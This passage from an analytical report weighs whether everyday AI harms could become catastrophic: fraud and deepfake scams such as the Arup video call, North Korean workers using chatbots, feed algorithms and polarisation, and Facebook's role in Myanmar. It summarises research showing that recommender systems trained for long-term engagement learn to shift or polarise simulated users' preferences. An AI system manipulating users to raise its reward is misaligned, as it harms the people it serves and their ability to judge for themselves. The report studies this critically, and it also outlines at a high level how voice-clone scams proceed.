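Both totals are too low because most victims never complain. The US Department of Justice has estimated that 15 per cent of fraud victims report to law enforcement, and a study that the FTC cites found that about 5 per cent complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Corrections for underreporting are very rough. The FTC's highest estimate for 2024 is $195.9 billion, and its estimates for older adults alone range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method (FTC, 2025).

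The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the losses reported to the FBI by 7.1, which gives $148.2 billion for 2025. The same multiplier gives $6.3 billion for AI-related losses. In the press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the federation wrote that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the FBI's total already includes the AI-related complaints, so the $6.3 billion is part of the $148.2 billion. The calculation assumes that victims of AI-related fraud report it as often as other victims do, which nobody has checked.

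### What an identity thief needs

The FTC received 1,358,253 reports of identity theft in 2025, up 19.6 per cent from 2024, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. (Experian sells credit monitoring, but the figures are the FTC's.) Credit cards were the largest category, with almost 600,000 reports.

A government survey gives a better estimate of how many people experience identity theft than complaints do, because it also counts victims who never complained. The 2021 survey found that about 23.9 million Americans, 9 per cent of those aged 16 or over, had been victims in the previous year, according to the Justice Department's Office for Victims of Crime. Their losses came to $16.4 billion. In 76 per cent of cases, the most recent theft involved only one type of existing account, such as a credit card.

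A thief needs a card number to misuse someone's credit card, and a picture of the owner's face doesn't reveal it. Thieves often get such details from companies that have failed to protect them. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) counted 1,803 data compromises in the first half of 2026. Companies sent victims more than 471 million notices, often several to the same person. Compared with leaks on this scale, one more caricature adds very little risk. The FBI's count of 460 AI-related identity theft complaints is surely too low, but it isn't evidence that selfies are an important source of identity theft.

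Faces matter more when a bank asks a new customer to hold up an identity document and look into the camera. A fraudster with a stolen document may try to pass this check with a deepfake. But the fraud still depends largely on the document, and the fraudster may be able to make the deepfake from the photo on it.

### A relative's voice on the phone

Voice cloning makes better use of what people post. A false family emergency goes roughly like this:

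1. The fraudster chooses a target and finds out whom they would pay to rescue. Public posts help a great deal, since they can show names, family ties and who is travelling.
2. The fraudster gets a recording of the relative speaking. A public video helps, and it needn't be long. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described a system that could imitate a voice from a three-second sample. A selfie contains no sound, so it is useless here.
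3. The target hears the cloned voice in distress, and often a supposed lawyer, police officer or kidnapper takes over and demands speed and secrecy. Posted details can make the story fit, but panic is what stops people from questioning it.
4. The target sends money in a form that is hard to recover, such as cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency. Posts don't help with this step. The fraudster needs accounts or accomplices to collect the money.
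5. The target can still hang up and ring the relative on a number they already have. No amount of posted video prevents that call. Some families also agree on a word to ask for, which works as long as nobody has posted it.

One of the best-known cases shows how hard it is to be sure that AI was involved. In January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona answered a call and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man demanded $1 million, then lowered his demand to $50,000. She soon learned that her daughter was safe, and she paid nothing. She later told a US Senate committee that the voice had been cloned with AI. It may have been, but nobody has publicly established this. Fraudsters were staging fake kidnappings long before they could clone voices, and a frightened parent may mistake even a poor imitation for their child.

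In 2025, victims told the FBI they had lost just over $5 million to distress scams of this sort, less than 1 per cent of all AI-related losses. The true figure is probably several times higher, but it would have to be enormously higher to approach the losses from investment fraud.

In December 2025 the FBI warned of a related scam in which criminals alter photos found online and send them to families as false proof that they are holding someone hostage. The scam can work with any clear photo, whether or not it comes from a picture trend.

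### The Arup video call

The best-documented deepfake fraud against a company happened in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee in the finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

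Hong Kong police said the criminals had made the imitations from publicly available video and audio. They had prepared the footage in advance, so the figures on the screen mostly gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the company involved, and said nobody had broken into its computer systems.

Public recordings helped the criminals fake the call, and Arup could hardly have avoided that, since senior managers give talks and interviews as part of their job. Public job profiles may also have helped the criminals find someone who could make payments. But they also needed five bank accounts, and the employee could still have phoned London to check. A rule that a second person must confirm any large transfer through a known number would have given the company another chance to stop the fraud, however good the deepfake was.

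AI probably made a real difference in this case, because the message had aroused suspicion and the call removed it. Most such frauds need nothing more elaborate than an email that seems to come from the boss. In 2025, companies and their staff reported $3 billion in losses to business email compromise, and only 1 per cent of that came from complaints that mentioned AI.

### Could fraud become a catastrophe?

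California's threshold for a catastrophic risk is $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The AI-related losses in the FBI's report total $893 million, and the federation's estimate of $6.3 billion is well above the threshold, but the FBI's total is spread over 22,364 complaints. At the average loss, it would take about 25,000 complaints to reach $1 billion. The Arup fraud is one of the largest known single losses to a deepfake, and someone would have to commit 40 frauds of that size in one operation to reach the threshold.

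AI could make much larger fraud operations possible. The FBI reports that investment fraudsters already use it to produce thousands of different conversations quickly. A system could conceivably run a scam against millions of people, from the first message to the transfer, without human supervision. That might count as a single incident, and the lack of human oversight would also matter under California's law. This is conjecture, since no reported fraud has worked this way at close to that scale.

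Even very large fraud losses might not damage a whole society as a catastrophe does. The FTC's highest estimate, $195.9 billion, is about 0.67 per cent of US GDP in 2024. Fraud also moves money from victims to criminals, whereas an earthquake or a war destroys what people own. A country can therefore suffer a great deal of fraud and keep functioning, even though some victims lose their pensions.

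#### Trust in payments and identity checks

People might also stop trusting the systems they use to pay and to prove who they are. There is good evidence that individual checks can fail. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his Lloyds Bank account. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Federal Reserve conference that a fraud crisis was coming and that banks should stop accepting voiceprints. Altman has a financial interest here, because he co-founded a company that sells a way to prove that someone is human, but Cox's test suggests that Altman was right about voiceprints.

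Payments can keep working when one kind of check fails, because banks can replace voiceprints, delay unusual transfers or ask for a second confirmation. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, almost three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC. The increase suggests that many people still trust strangers online too readily, since impostors would find fraud much harder if trust had collapsed.

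A sudden panic is more worrying than a slow loss of trust. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion as alarm spread through group chats and social media. A deepfake of a bank's chief executive announcing that the bank was insolvent might conceivably start such a run. But Silicon Valley Bank had real losses, and the government stopped the panic from spreading further by guaranteeing all its deposits. The nearest test with a fake came in May 2023, when a false picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on social media. Reassuringly, the US stock market dipped by only a fraction of a per cent and recovered within minutes.

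#### Money for criminals and for North Korea

The evidence that fraud pays for other serious harm is much firmer. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. In 2023 the UN human rights office cited credible estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be held in such conditions. Suffering on this scale would deserve attention even if it could never lead to anything worse. AI might reduce the demand for forced labour by writing the messages, or it might make the scam centres more profitable and help them grow. Neither effect has been measured.

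North Korean cybercrime is the only route here with a documented link to weapons of mass destruction. In February 2025 the FBI held North Korea responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That theft exceeded California's figure, but the thieves hacked a company rather than scamming consumers, and the FBI did not attribute the theft to AI. In 2024 a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea reported one government's estimate that cybercrime funded 40 per cent of the country's programmes for weapons of mass destruction.

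Another source of income for North Korea is remote work in information technology. North Koreans use false identities to get the jobs, and most of their wages go to the state. In August 2025 Anthropic said that some of them had used Claude to pass technical interviews and do the work, although they could not otherwise write code or communicate professionally in English. The UN panel's report put the income from all such workers at between $250 million and $600 million a year.

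There is therefore evidence for several of the steps linking a chatbot to a nuclear weapon: workers use the chatbot to get jobs, the jobs bring in money, and the state spends some of its money on weapons. How much AI contributes is unknown. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and the US government was already warning employers about these workers in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. A catastrophe would still require the country to use its weapons, or to sell them to someone who did, and extra wages do little to explain why it would do either.

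## Social media feeds: whether ranking changes what people want and believe

Unlike fraud, a social media feed could do political harm that nobody intended. Platforms such as Facebook and X have far more posts than anyone could read, so they use a feed-ranking algorithm to decide which posts each user sees and in what order. Most of these algorithms favour posts that the user is likely to click on, share or keep watching, because attention brings in advertising money.

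Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that rewarding an algorithm for clicks is dangerous because the algorithm can get more clicks by changing users so that they become easier to predict, as well as by showing them what they already like. Russell thought that people with extreme political views were more predictable, so pushing users towards the extremes would increase clicks. He listed a resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, and asked readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

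If Russell is right, an everyday app is already damaging whole societies, and better AI would make the damage worse.

### When it pays to change a user

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. Suppose a user likes football, recipes and a little politics. Because his interests are so varied, the feed often mispredicts what he will click on, and he clicks on 10 per cent of the posts he sees. If he became absorbed in a single political cause, the feed would predict his clicks more accurately and he would click on 15 per cent. Getting him there takes 100 posts about the cause, and he clicks on only 6 per cent of them while he is still lukewarm.

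| Posts shown | Clicks if the feed serves his present tastes | Clicks if the feed changes him first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6 |
| 180 | 18 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 141 |

An algorithm that counts only the next click will never start to change him, because the football always has a 10 per cent chance of a click and the alternative only 6 per cent. An algorithm that plans over 1,000 posts will accept the loss of four clicks over the first 100, because it ends up 41 ahead. It still gains clicks on average as long as those 100 posts change at least 9 per cent of users.

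In reinforcement learning, software tries different actions, and training strengthens whatever brings the most reward over time. If changing what users want or believe brings more clicks, the software can learn to do it without anyone programming that strategy, and without any representation of politics or wish to harm democracy.

Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but the political posts make the user angry and he clicks on 12 per cent of them from the start. The short-sighted algorithm will then show them too, and he will end up just as absorbed in the cause.

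In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for evidence of Russell's claim, and a commenter called reallyeli offered this simpler explanation. The commenter suggested that people click on extreme political posts, so the feed shows them more of these posts, and they become more extreme as a by-product. The user may be no better off under this explanation, but the remedy is different. Making the algorithm more short-sighted would remove the incentive Russell describes, but it would not stop the feed from promoting posts that are both harmful and immediately popular.

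It also means that finding extreme posts in a feed, or extreme people reading it, doesn't show that Russell's mechanism is at work. reallyeli proposed a better test, in which the algorithm chooses between a post that people are likely to click on and one that gets fewer clicks but makes those who do click more polarised. If the algorithm chose the second, it would be giving up clicks now for a more predictable user later. No platform is known to have published such a test.

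### What happened to simulated users

Researchers have shown in simulations that an algorithm can learn to change users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive to change users "present" if doing so would improve the algorithm's score, "revealed" if the training method lets the algorithm learn this, and "pursued" if the algorithm does it. In the football example, the incentive is present for both algorithms, but counting only the next click hides it.

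They also found that a developer can accidentally lead a system to act on a hidden incentive. They trained several copies of a simulated news recommender side by side, each learning only from short-term results, and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Users' interests then drifted earlier, faster and further, because this process kept the recommenders that happened to change users in ways that improved their results. Platforms also compare versions of their feeds and keep the more successful ones, which could have a similar effect if the comparisons ran long enough.

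The clearest demonstration that ranking can change what people want is a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users whose tastes lay in two parts of the circle chose less randomly, so a feed could get more engagement from them. An algorithm trained for long-term engagement shifted users' tastes strongly towards one of these parts. Its total engagement score was 7.49, about 31 per cent higher than the 5.71 of a short-sighted algorithm.

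The researchers then scored the same posts by the users' original tastes. The long-term algorithm's score fell to −0.08, compared with 1.99 for the short-sighted one. Its posts had no value by those original tastes, though they suited the tastes users had developed since. The short-sighted algorithm shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less far, so using a short-sighted algorithm does not fully prevent the change.

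Training with a penalty for unwanted changes worked much better. The long-term algorithm now scored 6.21 when judged by users' original tastes, but its engagement fell to 5.28, which is 30 per cent less than without the penalty. A company that depends on advertising would find that drop hard to accept.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) reports a similar result with another learning method. The algorithm used its early recommendations to polarise simulated users, then got clicks more reliably by recommending posts that matched their new views.

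These simulations show that the mechanism is possible, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the algorithm would act on its incentive, and they acknowledged that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nevertheless announced that their study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences". A reader could easily mistake this for a finding about Facebook or YouTube.

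Real platforms use methods that could reveal the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to use reinforcement learning, and a commenter in the forum discussion pointed to Facebook's experiments with using it for notifications. Researchers are still working on long-term engagement, as in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

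But zdgroff doubted that current algorithms could exploit it, because changing a person is hard and the gain would be tiny compared with that from showing posts the person already wants to click on. This is a good reason for scepticism. A simulated user has one source of information and a few tastes, while a real one also talks to friends, watches television and may delete the app, so it would be very hard for an algorithm to learn which post in March led to a click in June.

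### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A feed may change people without any plan to do so, and field experiments can test for this directly. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 4,965 active American users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76 per cent used the "For you" feed, in which an algorithm chooses and orders the posts. The other 24 per cent used the "Following" feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. Without X's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned each user to one of these feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

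Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved some opinions to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues important to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

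Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed, so these estimates are imprecise. For the question about Trump, the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly the range of effects that fit the data) runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that these loyalties may take longer than a few weeks to shift.

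Turning the algorithm off didn't reverse the change. Among the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who switched to the chronological one gave much the same answers as those who didn't. The difference on the Trump question was one point, well within the range of chance.

#### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They collected the posts several hundred participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. Posts from political activists made up more of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, while the share from news organisations was 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed and 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one.

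People new to the algorithm began to follow some of the accounts it showed them. By the end of the experiment, 11.7 per cent of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts keep appearing after the algorithm is turned off, and the researchers estimate that the newcomers' chronological feeds came to contain 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than they otherwise would have. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably followed accounts it showed them long before the experiment, so turning it off made little difference.

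This explanation fits the data well, but the asymmetry could also come from who chose the chronological feed. People had to change a setting to get it, and those who bother to do so may react differently to political posts. Differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't explain the asymmetry, though the researchers couldn't rule out differences in personality.

The experiment only partly supports Russell. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological one, so an algorithm that selected posts only for their popularity could have produced the result. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, similarly suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that changes in attitude may be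 a by-product of competition for attention. The experiment also cannot show whether X favoured conservative posts on purpose.

### Why the Meta experiments found no political effect

Three years earlier, much larger experiments had found nothing comparable. Academics worked on them with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US election. One experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved some users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. It covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Users given the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

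Two related experiments also found no effect on polarisation. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes. In the other experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from people's feeds. This reduced the political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but it also reduced their knowledge of current events.

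Meta's involvement is a reason for suspicion, although the academics had the final say over what they published and Meta could refuse a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. A more serious problem is that Meta was running emergency measures against misinformation during the election, as Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024, so the experiments compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

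The experiments that found "no significant effect" on affective polarisation could reliably detect changes as small as about 0.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or roughly 0.026 a year, according to the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. A three-month experiment could therefore miss an effect as large as an average year's increase.

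### Moving hostile posts up or down

A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have pushed people's feelings in opposite directions. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) avoided this problem by changing only one kind of post.

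In the summer of 2024, researchers recruited 1,256 X users and gave them a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. Posts with at least four of the eight made up about 11 per cent of what people saw. The extension pushed nearly all of these posts far down the feed for one group and added about 11 such posts a day for another.

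After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with three years or more of the national trend, which makes a change of about two points in a hundred sound dramatic. The change also may not last. The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, and by then the effects on anger and sadness that people had reported while scrolling were no longer detectable.

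A longer experiment suggests that changing a feed can affect people's feelings for as long as the change lasts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. Some of the rankings promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value, and another added news from credible sources. Over six months, the rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations.

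That effect is just below what the Meta experiments could reliably detect, so headlines saying that feeds "do" or "don't" polarise people can describe results that hardly differ. Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on policy views on either company's platforms, so the experiments also disagree less about those views than they seem to. Only the X experiment separately tested the effect of turning the algorithm on, and nobody has published a comparable test on Facebook.

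X may also be a special case, because it is unusually political and its new owner had made many changes by 2023. It still promoted divisive posts after that experiment. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) found 39 per cent more toxic content and 32 per cent more polarising content in the "For you" feed than in the "Following" feed. This doesn't show how far people believe what they see.

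All these experiments may understate the true effect, because they change the feeds of a few thousand people and leave everyone else's alone. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may learn to write more of them, and then even people with a chronological feed will see more anger. An experiment that compares two groups of users can't detect a change that affects both. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this problem with the Meta results.

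### From a few percentage points to a catastrophe

A shift of 5.5 points can matter in politics. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, estimates that 54 to 55 million American adults use X. If 24 per cent of them used the chronological feed and all switched to the algorithm, a 5.5-point effect would change about 700,000 people's minds on the Trump investigations. That figure is probably too high, because the experiment covered only active users, who see more of the feed than occasional visitors do. For comparison, about 43,000 votes in three states decided the 2020 presidential election. Changing someone's opinion about an investigation is different from changing their vote, but it would be rash to rule out a feed tipping a close election.

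An election tipped by a feed could change how a country handles nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI. A television debate or a rise in the price of petrol could have the same effect, and the change could reduce the danger as easily as increase it. Calling the feed a risk factor for catastrophe would require a reason to think that it systematically favours more dangerous decisions.

Polarisation might be that reason. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed a chain leading from recommendations through polarisation to political deadlock. The experiments support part of its first step, since moving hostile posts up or down changes how people feel about the other party. The evidence for the later steps is weaker. Stray and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether such feelings make people more willing to accept political violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their own rankings reduced polarisation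 but had no detectable effect on support for partisan violence.

Feeds are also unlikely to be the main cause of the long rise in American polarisation, which began decades before Facebook existed. Boxell and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2012 polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Several other rich countries, where people use many of the same platforms, had no such rise. Feeds may have contributed more since 2012, but an account of how they could lead to catastrophe can't rest on the assumption that they caused most of the polarisation.

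Russell's larger fear is a loss of collective control, in which a society can no longer recognise that something is going wrong and change course. No feed experiment has measured this. The experiments do show that people can rearrange a feed with a browser extension without necessarily ruining the platform's business. With the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, people spent about 20 seconds a day longer on X, though slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit. But platforms decide how to rank posts, and outsiders can't make them adopt a better method without a law.

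The persistence of followed accounts is more worrying if small harms accumulate. If a feed's influence outlasts the feed, switching off the algorithm may no longer undo the harm by the time a government has clear proof of it. Even so, this is far from losing control, because people can easily unfollow accounts and other events can change their minds again.

Experiments on the feeds of 2020 to 2024 also can't establish a limit on what more capable systems could do. A feed can only choose among existing posts, while an AI system that writes its own could tailor them to each reader. A chatbot trained on its users' approval likewise has an incentive to change those users. The American results are also weak evidence about countries with weaker courts, few independent newspapers and a recent history of mass violence, such as Myanmar when Facebook arrived there.

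## Facebook in Myanmar and the argument that everyday harms add up

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began driving the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the western state of Rakhine. Soldiers, politicians and Buddhist nationalists had been using Facebook to portray the Rohingya as terrorists and illegal immigrants. The army's campaign is among the gravest harms with a documented link to a consumer platform.

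Most Rohingya had no citizenship, and the state restricted where they could travel, whom they could marry and how many children they could have. Early on 25 August, a Rohingya armed group attacked a military base and up to 30 security posts, killing 12 members of the security forces. Within hours the army launched what it called "clearance operations" against hundreds of villages. Soldiers shot people as they fled, raped women and girls on a massive scale and burned families in their homes.

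The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) relied on satellite images and interviews with 875 victims and witnesses because Myanmar's government didn't cooperate. The mission found that nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh within a year, and that at least 392 villages had been partly or completely destroyed. It considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, spoke of at least 10,000 deaths when he presented the findings, according to UN Geneva (2018).

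This was a catastrophe, though not an existential one. Ten thousand deaths is 200 times the casualty threshold in California's SB 53, although that law would not have applied, because an algorithm that ranks posts is not a frontier model. So a consumer app can contribute to a catastrophe, but it is much harder to establish how much Facebook contributed to this one.

### What three investigations found

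The UN investigators called the role of social media "significant" and wrote that for most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. They described the company's response to hate speech as slow and ineffective. But they left open how far posts had led to real violence, and asked for an independent study. They also regretted that Facebook couldn't tell them how much hate speech had spread in the country. In March 2018, six months before the report, Darusman had spoken of a "determining role", as Time reported, which is a stronger claim than the report's evidence supports.

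Facebook paid the non-profit consultancy BSR to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR's staff visited the country twice and consulted about 60 people for the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018). They concluded that a minority of users were exploiting Facebook to incite violence. They also blamed weak laws, deep-rooted prejudice and the population's inexperience in judging information online, and thought Facebook alone could not solve the problem.

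BSR didn't set out to investigate atrocities or audit the company, and it acknowledged that nobody fully understood how posts were connected to offline violence. In a column carried by Techyes (2018) that November, a critic complained that BSR hadn't taken the chance to find out. The critic wanted to know how features such as share buttons contribute to lynch mobs, but found a long account of Myanmar's politics instead.

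The harshest conclusion came from Amnesty International, which held in 2022 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had substantially contributed to the abuses because its algorithms actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Amnesty drew on interviews with refugees and on internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had leaked. Those documents are damaging, but much of their content concerns Facebook in general or other countries. In a 2016 presentation, for example, Facebook researchers attributed 64 per cent of all extremist group joins to the company's own recommendation tools, but they were studying political groups in Germany.

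### The army, the moderators and the algorithm

The investigations all found that people used Facebook to spread hatred and that the company did too little about it. They reached different conclusions about whether its algorithm made matters worse. An army publishing propaganda, a company failing to remove it and an algorithm recommending it to new readers are separate causes, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

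The case against the army is by far the strongest. Troops and equipment began arriving in northern Rakhine in early August, weeks before the armed group's attack, and the army recruited and armed local men. The UN investigators concluded that commanders had planned the operations. At their height, the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on Facebook that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job". (The authorities call the Rohingya "Bengali" to imply that they are foreigners.)

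The army also ran a secret propaganda operation. In October 2018, *The New York Times* reported that as many as 700 people had worked on it, attracting followers with pages about pop stars and models and then using those pages to spread propaganda. Koumjian (2024) announced in *Reports on Myanmar Military's Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech Campaign* that UN investigators had traced a covert military network that systematically spread hate speech on Facebook during the 2017 operations.

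There is also good evidence that Facebook's moderation was weak. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook says human rights report shows it should do more in Myanmar* notes that Reuters found Facebook had failed to act promptly on numerous warnings from organisations in Myanmar. Reuters also reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese.

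Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, reported that Facebook itself found only 13 per cent of the posts it acted on as hate speech in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, and 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2018. That is an improvement, but the percentage counts only posts that Facebook acted on, so it doesn't show how many it missed. By then the company had hired 99 reviewers who spoke the country's languages, or one for every 200,000 users. Its software also worked poorly because most people in Myanmar typed Burmese in a format not used elsewhere.

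Facebook's moderation has since improved. In later monitoring, Human Rights Myanmar tracked hate posts that international law allows or requires governments to restrict, and found that Facebook had removed over half of them before the group reported them. The Rohingya were still the most frequent target.

The evidence that Facebook's algorithm promoted hatred in 2017 is mostly indirect. Opinio Juris' *The Role of Social Media is Significant* (2018) made the argument early, but relied on general reports about Facebook and a study of Germany. The best-known test in Myanmar came after the army had seized power in February 2021. Researchers at the campaign group Global Witness opened a new account, liked a military fan page and looked at the pages Facebook then recommended. They reported in *Myanmar's military massacred civilians* that the algorithm was promoting content that broke Facebook's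 own rules. The algorithm was probably no better at avoiding such content in 2017, when the company was paying less attention, but this is an inference from a small test nearly four years later.

Only this last cause makes Myanmar a case of harm by AI. If the problem was that Facebook let the army post and was slow to delete the posts, a website that simply showed the newest posts first could have done much the same damage.

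### Meta's reply and the lawsuit

Facebook accepted part of the criticism quickly. When it published BSR's assessment in November 2018, Warofka wrote that before that year "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. The company had already removed Min Aung Hlaing's account and dozens of others, with a combined following of almost 12 million. In 2020 it began giving UN investigators data it had saved from the removed accounts, and in 2022 it told Amnesty that it supported efforts to hold the army accountable. Facebook did not concede in any of these responses that its algorithm had caused violence.

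In December 2021, Rohingya refugees sued Meta in California for more than $150 billion. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the refugees' lawyers asked the court to apply the law of Myanmar if necessary. A federal judge dismissed the case because the refugees had sued too late, without deciding whether Facebook caused any of the violence. The refugees appealed.

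### Would it have happened without Facebook?

The army and local mobs had forced Rohingya from their homes several times before most people in Myanmar could use the internet. The figures for 1978 and 1991–92 are common estimates, and the others come from the UN investigators.

| Period | People forced from their homes | Facebook in Myanmar |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | about 200,000 | did not exist |
| 1991–92 | about 250,000 | did not exist |
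| 2012 | more than 140,000, mostly Rohingya | very few people online |
| from October 2016 | about 87,000 | millions of users |
| August 2017 to August 2018 | nearly 725,000 | around 20 million users by mid-2018 |

The earlier expulsions make it very likely that the army could have attacked the Rohingya in 2017 without Facebook. They don't show that it would have done so on the same scale, since the 2017 expulsion was about three times as large as any before it. But other things had changed besides Facebook. The 2012 violence had segregated the two communities, a Rohingya armed group had formed, and the army was looking for a way to appear as the nation's protector.

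Researchers can sometimes measure how much propaganda contributes to a massacre. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the radio station RTLM urged its listeners to kill Tutsis. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the station with similar ones where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 10 per cent of the violence to the broadcasts.

There appears to be no comparable estimate for Myanmar. If the Rwandan share applied there, Facebook would account for about 1,000 of 10,000 deaths. That may be too high, because the killing in Rakhine was led by soldiers who had orders from central command, whether or not they had seen a post. In Rwanda, far more of the killers were ordinary people whom a broadcast might sway. Facebook may have mattered more by making the operations popular, so that the generals faced no pressure at home to stop. The UN investigators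 found that the army had become more popular among the Buddhist majority, but didn't measure how much of this was due to Facebook.

### Two chains from today's AI to extinction

A single atrocity can't show whether everyday technology makes larger catastrophes more likely. For that, someone has to describe how the harm would spread. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do this in more detail than most, and two of their chains run all the way from existing AI to an existential catastrophe. One of them works through information:

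1. Feeds promote posts that provoke anger, because these hold attention well, and false claims and conspiracy theories spread with them.
2. People become more polarised, less well informed and less willing to trust their government.
3. When a dangerous virus appears, politicians can't agree on a response, and fewer people quarantine, wear masks or get vaccinated.
4. The virus kills many more people than it otherwise would, and in the worst case humanity never recovers.

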